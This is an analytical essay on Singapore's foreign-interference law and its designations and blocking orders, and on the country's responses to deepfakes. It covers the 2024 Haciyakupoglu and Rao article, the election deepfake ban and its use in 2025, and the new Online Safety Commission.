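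Many of the examples come from universities. A doctoral student criticises the law against gay sex, which was still in force then, in a journal published by a research centre in Osaka. A researcher and a co-author at an overseas university argue in an article that Singapore should give migrant workers better access to healthcare. A political scientist gives a webinar on Singaporean politics, which the University of Sydney hosts and anyone in Singapore can watch for free. Other critics worried about a charity that co-hosts an event with an embassy, or a foreign-funded church that takes a position on abortion.

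The government replies that the offences do not cover Singaporeans acting of their own accord, foreigners who comment openly or people who act unintentionally. This answers the fear of prison in most of these examples. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because the tests for directions and designations don't contain the same exceptions. For both, the government relies on the public interest requirement, and for directions it also relies on the tribunal. These safeguards depend on how officials use their discretion, which is what worried the critics.

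The concern continued after the debate on the bill. In February 2024, He Ting Ru of the Workers' Party referred to the Act's "wide drafting" when she asked how politically significant persons could get clarification about their duties, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Avenues for Politically Significant Persons* (2024).

Some of the distrust came from Shanmugam's 2019 speech at RSIS, in which he named New Naratif and The Online Citizen as local examples of "nascent attempts" at foreign interference. The historian PJ Thum and the journalist Kirsten Han founded New Naratif, a website, with substantial foreign funding. Shanmugam said The Online Citizen used foreigners to write exclusively negative articles about Singapore. The foreign money and writers may justify questions, but they don't establish hostile intent or deception, and the government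 would need to show both under the 2020 definition.

### Who the government has designated

The Ministry of Home Affairs' *PSP Designations* lists eight designations up to April 2025. The first two, in December 2023, were the human rights groups Think Centre and MARUAH, which were designated automatically because they were already subject to the Political Donations Act.

The first person the Registrar chose was Philip Chan, a 59-year-old businessman from Hong Kong who had become a Singaporean citizen. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Intended Designation of Chan Man Ping Philip As Politically Significant Person* (2024) announced on 2 February that the Registrar considered him susceptible to influence by foreign actors. Chan objected, but the Registrar designated him on 26 February. He could still live and speak in Singapore, subject to disclosure requirements. This was much milder than the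 treatment of Huang Jing, whom the government could expel because he was a permanent resident.

In July 2024 the Registrar designated the National Trades Union Congress, the country's trade union confederation and a long-standing ally of the ruling party. This suggests that the government does not use designation only on its critics.

In April 2025, the Registrar designated the property tycoon Robert Ng and three of his children as politically significant. The basis was their declarations, required by the Act, that they were members of foreign legislatures or political organisations. None of them objected. The ministry said it was not acting because of any "egregious activity", according to Singapore Law Watch's *Property tycoon Robert Ng and three children to be designated politically significant*.

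In the 2020 report's terms, an openly declared membership is closer to influence than to interference. Designation is therefore better understood as a precaution than as a finding of wrongdoing, and the disclosure duties are modest enough for a precaution. But the government gives the same label to a man it considers susceptible to foreign influence and to a family it does not accuse of anything. Newspaper readers may miss the difference, particularly because the law has "foreign interference" in its name.

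### The 95 accounts and the cases of 2026

The government first used its power to issue directions on 19 July 2024, when it ordered Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X to block users in Singapore from seeing 95 accounts. The accounts belonged to a network linked to Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman, critic of the Chinese Communist Party and convicted fraudster. They had published coordinated posts alleging that China controlled Singapore and had been involved in choosing its new generation of leaders, according to The Star's *S'pore orders social media sites to block 95 accounts* (2024).

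The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Account Restriction Directions* argued that the timing of the posts, during Singapore's change of leadership, indicated deliberate planning. Timing alone is weak evidence, since people naturally talk about a new leader. Coordination among 95 accounts is much better evidence, and the case comes fairly close to the 2020 definition, which covers non-state actors such as Guo. The minister nevertheless relied on section 21(1), which allowed him to act without showing that a hostile campaign had begun, on the grounds that the network could use the accounts against Singapore. A POFMA correction would have answered individual claims but left the accounts free to make new ones.

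This was still the only order on the ministry's public list when it updated the page in January 2026, although the list leaves out orders for technical information. So far the government has used the power sparingly, and the one published order does not resemble the critics' scenarios. A list of orders would not show whether academics or charities have become more cautious.

In 2026 the government used other laws in two cases with a foreign element. On 23 April it had internet providers block six foreign-run websites that posed as Singaporean ones. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Six inauthentic websites blocked* (2026) said that the sites could be used for hostile information campaigns, which is the language of FICA, but Mothership's *6 fake 'S'pore news' websites operated by foreign actors blocked by govt* (2026) reported that they were blocked under the Broadcasting Act. One possible reason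 is that FICA's power to act before a campaign starts covers accounts and technical information, but does not clearly extend to blocking a whole website. The sites were foreign and deceptive, but the ministry was describing what they might do, so they met only part of the 2020 definition.

On 6 June the police ordered Google, Meta and X to block 14 posts containing inflammatory claims about Singapore's Indian community, this time under the Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023. The ministry thought the content probably came from a China-based platform but found no evidence of a coordinated state campaign, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore blocks 14 social media posts targeting Indian community* (2026). Tong and Teo, both still ministers, condemned the posts as attempts from abroad to divide Singaporeans. Under the 2020 definition, foreign origin alone does not make a post interference.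 Because the police used a law on online crime, they could have the posts blocked without deciding whether anyone had planned them as an attack on Singapore.

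## Deepfakes: the 2024 article and the election ban

In early November 2024, students at the Singapore Sports School made deepfake nude images of their female classmates and passed them around. Soon afterwards, news broke that more than 100 public servants, including five ministers, had received extortion emails with "compromising" deepfake images. Haciyakupoglu and Anuradha Rao (2024) start from these two cases in their opinion article *Singapore Battles Against Deepfakes, Consent, and Digital Harms in the AI Age*, which The Diplomat published on 16 December.

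### What the article argues

Haciyakupoglu and Rao conclude from the two cases that anyone can become a target, famous or not. The cases call for different responses. An official who gets such an email should report it and neither reply nor pay. At the school, the people who made the images and the girls in them were minors who knew one another. The school's punishments included caning, suspension and a bar on sports trips, and some parents wanted expulsion. Haciyakupoglu and Rao are more interested in what the students understood about consent than in the punishments. They are also concerned with the influence of the "manosphere", the online spaces they associate with toxic ideas of masculinity. They want better sexuality education and regular training in how to behave online.

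The authors also look at who supplies the tools. Deepfake software needs less and less source material. Some companies build in safeguards, but smaller firms may lack the means or motivation to do so. The authors call for "a wider discussion" of the responsibilities of AI developers and of those who provide code or make deepfakes for others. This request is mild because they don't say what the duties should be or who would enforce them. They are firmer about governments, which they say must make sure that companies follow good practice where there are no enforceable rules, and must be able to step in.

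The authors argue that a criminal offence may not help the victim much. Singapore's Penal Code already covered doctored photos, but a victim may not know who made the image, it may have circulated in a large online group long before she found out, and the people responsible may live abroad. Reporting is also distressing, so the authors want police trained to handle such cases sensitively.

They argue that women and girls are particularly harmed, and that sexual deepfakes can affect victims in ways similar to sexual assault. They rely on others' research, including a study by the group SG Her Empowerment in which more than half of the young participants named the sexualisation or objectification of women as a negative effect of generative AI. They say women face a greater risk from some, if not all, forms of image-based abuse. According to RSIS, Haciyakupoglu had already co-edited a book on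 gender and security in digital space, spoken on gender and disinformation for UN Women in 2021, and written with Yasmine Wong in 2022 about gendered cyber abuse in Southeast Asia.

The 2024 article recommends combining detection tools, regulation and public awareness. Detection is the least useful of these for the girls at the sports school. A voter who learns that a video of a politician is fake can disregard it, but the students who shared the nude images presumably knew they were fake, and their classmates were still harmed. Advice to share photographs carefully is also of limited use, because an ordinary picture of a face may be enough to make a deepfake.

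The authors mention the election ban in a single clause, writing that deepfakes in the Indian, Indonesian and American elections prompted Singapore to pass it that October. They do not assess the ban.

### Which deepfakes POFMA fits

Singapore already had a law, POFMA, that covered some deepfakes. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, Teo (2024) told Parliament that ministers can use it against a deepfake that contains a false statement of fact. The law applies whether or not the author used AI. If a synthetic newsreader announced that the state had spent its reserves, the government could check its own accounts and publish the correct figure.

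Suppose the fake is a recording of an opposition candidate insulting voters at a private dinner, and the government has no record of the dinner. A spokesperson for the Ministry of Digital Development and Information told Mothership (2024) that with POFMA, "we respond when the Government knows what the fact is", as it does with the reserves or housing prices, but that it is much harder to establish what an individual did or did not say. The candidate has to come forward. A minister who used POFMA here would also be judging whether a political rival was telling the truth.

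POFMA is poorly suited to sexual deepfakes for other reasons. Its usual remedy is a notice that leaves the original online, so people can still see the image of the victim. Its list of public interests also does not obviously include a schoolgirl's privacy.

The government also planned a new code of practice under POFMA. Teo said the code, which the government meant to finalise in 2025, would require the major social media services to counter the abuse of manipulated content at all times, for example by labelling it. This comes close to what Haciyakupoglu and Rao ask of companies, but it applies to platforms. MDDI's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024) said that creators of AI-generated content share responsibility for a safe information space, but it announced no duties for the developers of the tools.

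### How the election ban works

Parliament unanimously supported the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill on 15 October 2024, whereas POFMA had been contested. Teo drew her evidence from abroad, citing a fake recording of a Slovak politician discussing election rigging, which spread just before the country's pre-election silence period. He lost after leading in the polls, but she acknowledged that nobody could say whether the recording was the reason.

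The ban prohibits publishing content that meets all four of these conditions:

1. it is online election advertising, meaning material that one can reasonably regard as intended to help or harm a party or candidate;
2. someone generated or altered it digitally, whether with AI or with older methods such as Photoshop, dubbing and splicing;
3. it shows a candidate saying or doing something that he or she did not say or do;
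4. it is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it.

The fourth condition is easy to meet, since only some people need to find the content believable. Flattering fakes are illegal too. Cartoons, beauty filters and obviously unrealistic memes remain legal. Sharing a prohibited video or paying to boost it also counts as publishing it, although people have a defence if they did not know it was false and had no reason to. A label saying "made with AI" does not make a video legal. Teo (2024), in *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, explained that viewers may miss a label and others can remove it before sharing the video.

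The ban begins when the government issues the writ calling the election and ends when polls close. Until Nomination Day, it protects only prospective candidates who have paid their deposit and let the Elections Department publish their names. After that, it protects all successfully nominated candidates. Two members of Parliament wanted a longer ban, and South Korea's lasts 90 days. Teo answered that Singapore cannot count back from polling day because nobody knows the date until the writ is issued.

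A candidate who finds a fake video of herself asks the Returning Officer, who runs the election, to review it, and declares that it misrepresents her. The officer's team does its own technical assessment. One of the government's tools, AlchemiX, compares a suspect video with a recording of the speaker's real voice. If the complaint is valid, the officer can order the person who posted the video, the platform or an internet provider to remove it or block access to it in Singapore. Teo expected them to comply within hours. The officer can act without a declaration only in exceptional cases, such as when the facts are widely known.

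A social media company that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million. Anyone else faces a fine of up to S$1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration risks a fine of up to S$2,000 and disqualification from office, and may lose the seat if elected. People who think the officer wrongly removed their content can ask for a review and then go to court.

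The ban has two main exemptions, one for authorised news agencies, so that they can report on a fake, and one for private and domestic communication. The ministry counts a family group chat as private, but not a 500-person WhatsApp group on current affairs that strangers can join. In *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill*, He (2024) supported the ban for the Workers' Party but raised concerns about both exemptions.

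The procedure partly meets the objection that Haciyakupoglu raised in her work on Malaysia, where officials dismissed damaging reports about their own government as fake. Under the ban, an election official, rather than a minister, decides and has to check the claim. But a candidate could still dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The technical assessment might expose the lie. If it didn't, voters would go to the polls without hearing the recording, and the heaviest penalty, losing the seat, would not affect a candidate who had lost the election.

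Another weakness is that the ban covers only candidates. Two members of Parliament asked about fake endorsements by celebrities or influencers, and Teo replied that there was no clear way to decide who was influential enough to protect. The problem arose on 15 April 2025, when Halimah Yacob, a former president, reported a video to the police, saying it used AI to show her criticising the government, according to Mothership's *Ex-president Halimah Yacob says video of her making 'negative statements' about govt* (2025). The government issued the writ the same day, but she was not a candidate.

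### The election of May 2025

Singapore voted on 3 May 2025, after nine days of campaigning. Goh (2025) reported in *Countering misinformation requires both laws and access to trusted news sources* that the authorities used neither POFMA nor the new ban during the election. Teo (2025) said in *Remarks By Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Press Club Awards 2025* that there had been no surge in malicious synthetic content and that people had mostly used AI for memes, parodies and light-hearted voiceovers.

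Carol Soon, a communications scholar at the National University of Singapore, discussed the election at a CENS conference that October. Haciyakupoglu edited the proceedings with Dymples Leong, but the views are the speakers'. According to RSIS's *DRUMS 2025* (2026), Soon cited a survey in which one in three respondents had regularly come across AI-manipulated content in the run-up to the vote. She suggested three possible reasons why the figure was not higher: people had shown restraint, the ban had deterred them, or some fakes were too realistic for voters to notice.

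The lack of orders doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The third is a good reason to doubt the survey figure, since people cannot report fakes they failed to recognise. It is less likely to explain why nobody used the ban, because a candidate would know that a video of her was false even if it fooled everyone else. But she would have to see the video first, and she would probably never see one that stayed in private chats.

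The ban does not cover family chats, for good reasons of privacy, but a fake may well be more persuasive there than on a public page. At the same conference, the anthropologist Sahana Udupa argued that how extreme content spreads has more impact than how sophisticated the technology is. She described political operatives who join trusted WhatsApp groups, where members may feel obliged to agree with a message or pass it on, especially if it comes from a senior relative. This fits what Haciyakupoglu and Zhang heard from protesters in Istanbul, who judged a message partly by who sent it.

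Some deceptive uses of AI fell outside the ban. Marketing-Interactive's *Laws alone not enough to combat deepfakes and misinformation, says minister* (2025) reports that more than 20 fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram spread misleading posts about political parties in April. Many reportedly used AI-generated images to pose as Singaporeans. The ban covered false depictions of candidates, so it did not apply to portraits of people who don't exist. The ministry said it was watching such accounts for signs of foreign interference.

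During the campaign, the government ordered Meta to block several Facebook posts by foreigners, but not because they were deepfakes. The home affairs ministry and the Elections Department announced the orders on 25 April (MHA 2025). They named three authors: two politicians from the Malaysian Islamist party PAS and an Australian who had given up his Singaporean citizenship. One of the politicians had expressed support for a candidate. The Australian had accused Malay-Muslim members of Parliament of failing their community, and the other politician reposted him.

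The legal basis was section 61N of the Parliamentary Elections Act, not FICA. The Act bars foreigners from publishing any election advertising, so the authorities did not have to show deception or hostile intent. By the standard of the 2020 RSIS report, a foreign politician who openly backs a candidate is exercising influence rather than interference, but the ministry said the posts "interfere with our domestic politics". Still, the rule is the kind of red line the report recommended, because foreigners can learn of it beforehand.

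### New remedies for victims

The sports school case relates to a different set of laws. Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act on 5 November 2025, eleven months after the article appeared. The Act covers 13 kinds of online harm, according to the Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025*. The commission that deals with complaints opened on 29 June 2026 and began with five of them: intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse, harassment, stalking and doxxing (publishing someone's personal details). The other eight will follow in stages.

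The commission can order platforms and the administrators of online groups to remove content, and it can restrict offenders' accounts. *New Online Safety Commission opens its doors to help victims* (Lee and Koh, 2026) reports that platforms had previously taken four days or more to respond to victims. Victims of harassment or stalking must first report the content to the platform, while victims of intimate image abuse can go straight to the commission. The commission received about 200 reports in its first month, according to *Young victims of doxing among 200 cases S'pore's Online Safety Commission* (Koh, 2026). This figure shows demand for the service but doesn't measure how quickly the images were removed.

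These powers address several of the barriers that Haciyakupoglu and Rao described. A victim can now have an image removed without knowing who made it, and the commission can make platforms hand over information about the user responsible, according to Mothership's *S'pore plans new Online Safety Commission* (2025). The power over group administrators is relevant to images that circulate in large communities. An order to a platform can also work when the perpetrator lives abroad, although a small foreign website might ignore it. Parts of the Act that took effect on the same day create statutory torts, civil wrongs for which a victim can sue.

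Chew Han Ei of the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singaporean think tank, told the CENS conference that the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill clarifies that obscene material includes synthetic media such as deepfakes. He said the bill targets large-scale distribution and leaves private, consensual exchanges alone. The clarification makes it harder for distributors to argue that AI-made images don't count as obscene material. The bill does less to address the article's main criticism, that victims struggle to use existing offences.

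Late discovery remains a problem because the commission cannot act on an image that nobody has reported. A 2026 analysis from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy similarly criticises Singapore's legal tools as often strongest after the harm had surfaced. It recommends faster reporting and stronger duties for platforms but advises against regulating deepfake technology as a whole. Haciyakupoglu and Rao wanted the discussion to include the people who build and sell deepfake tools. The Ministry of Law describes the 2025 Act as placing responsibilities on those who post harmful content, run online spaces or operate platforms. This list does not include developers of apps that turn a classmate's photograph into a nude.
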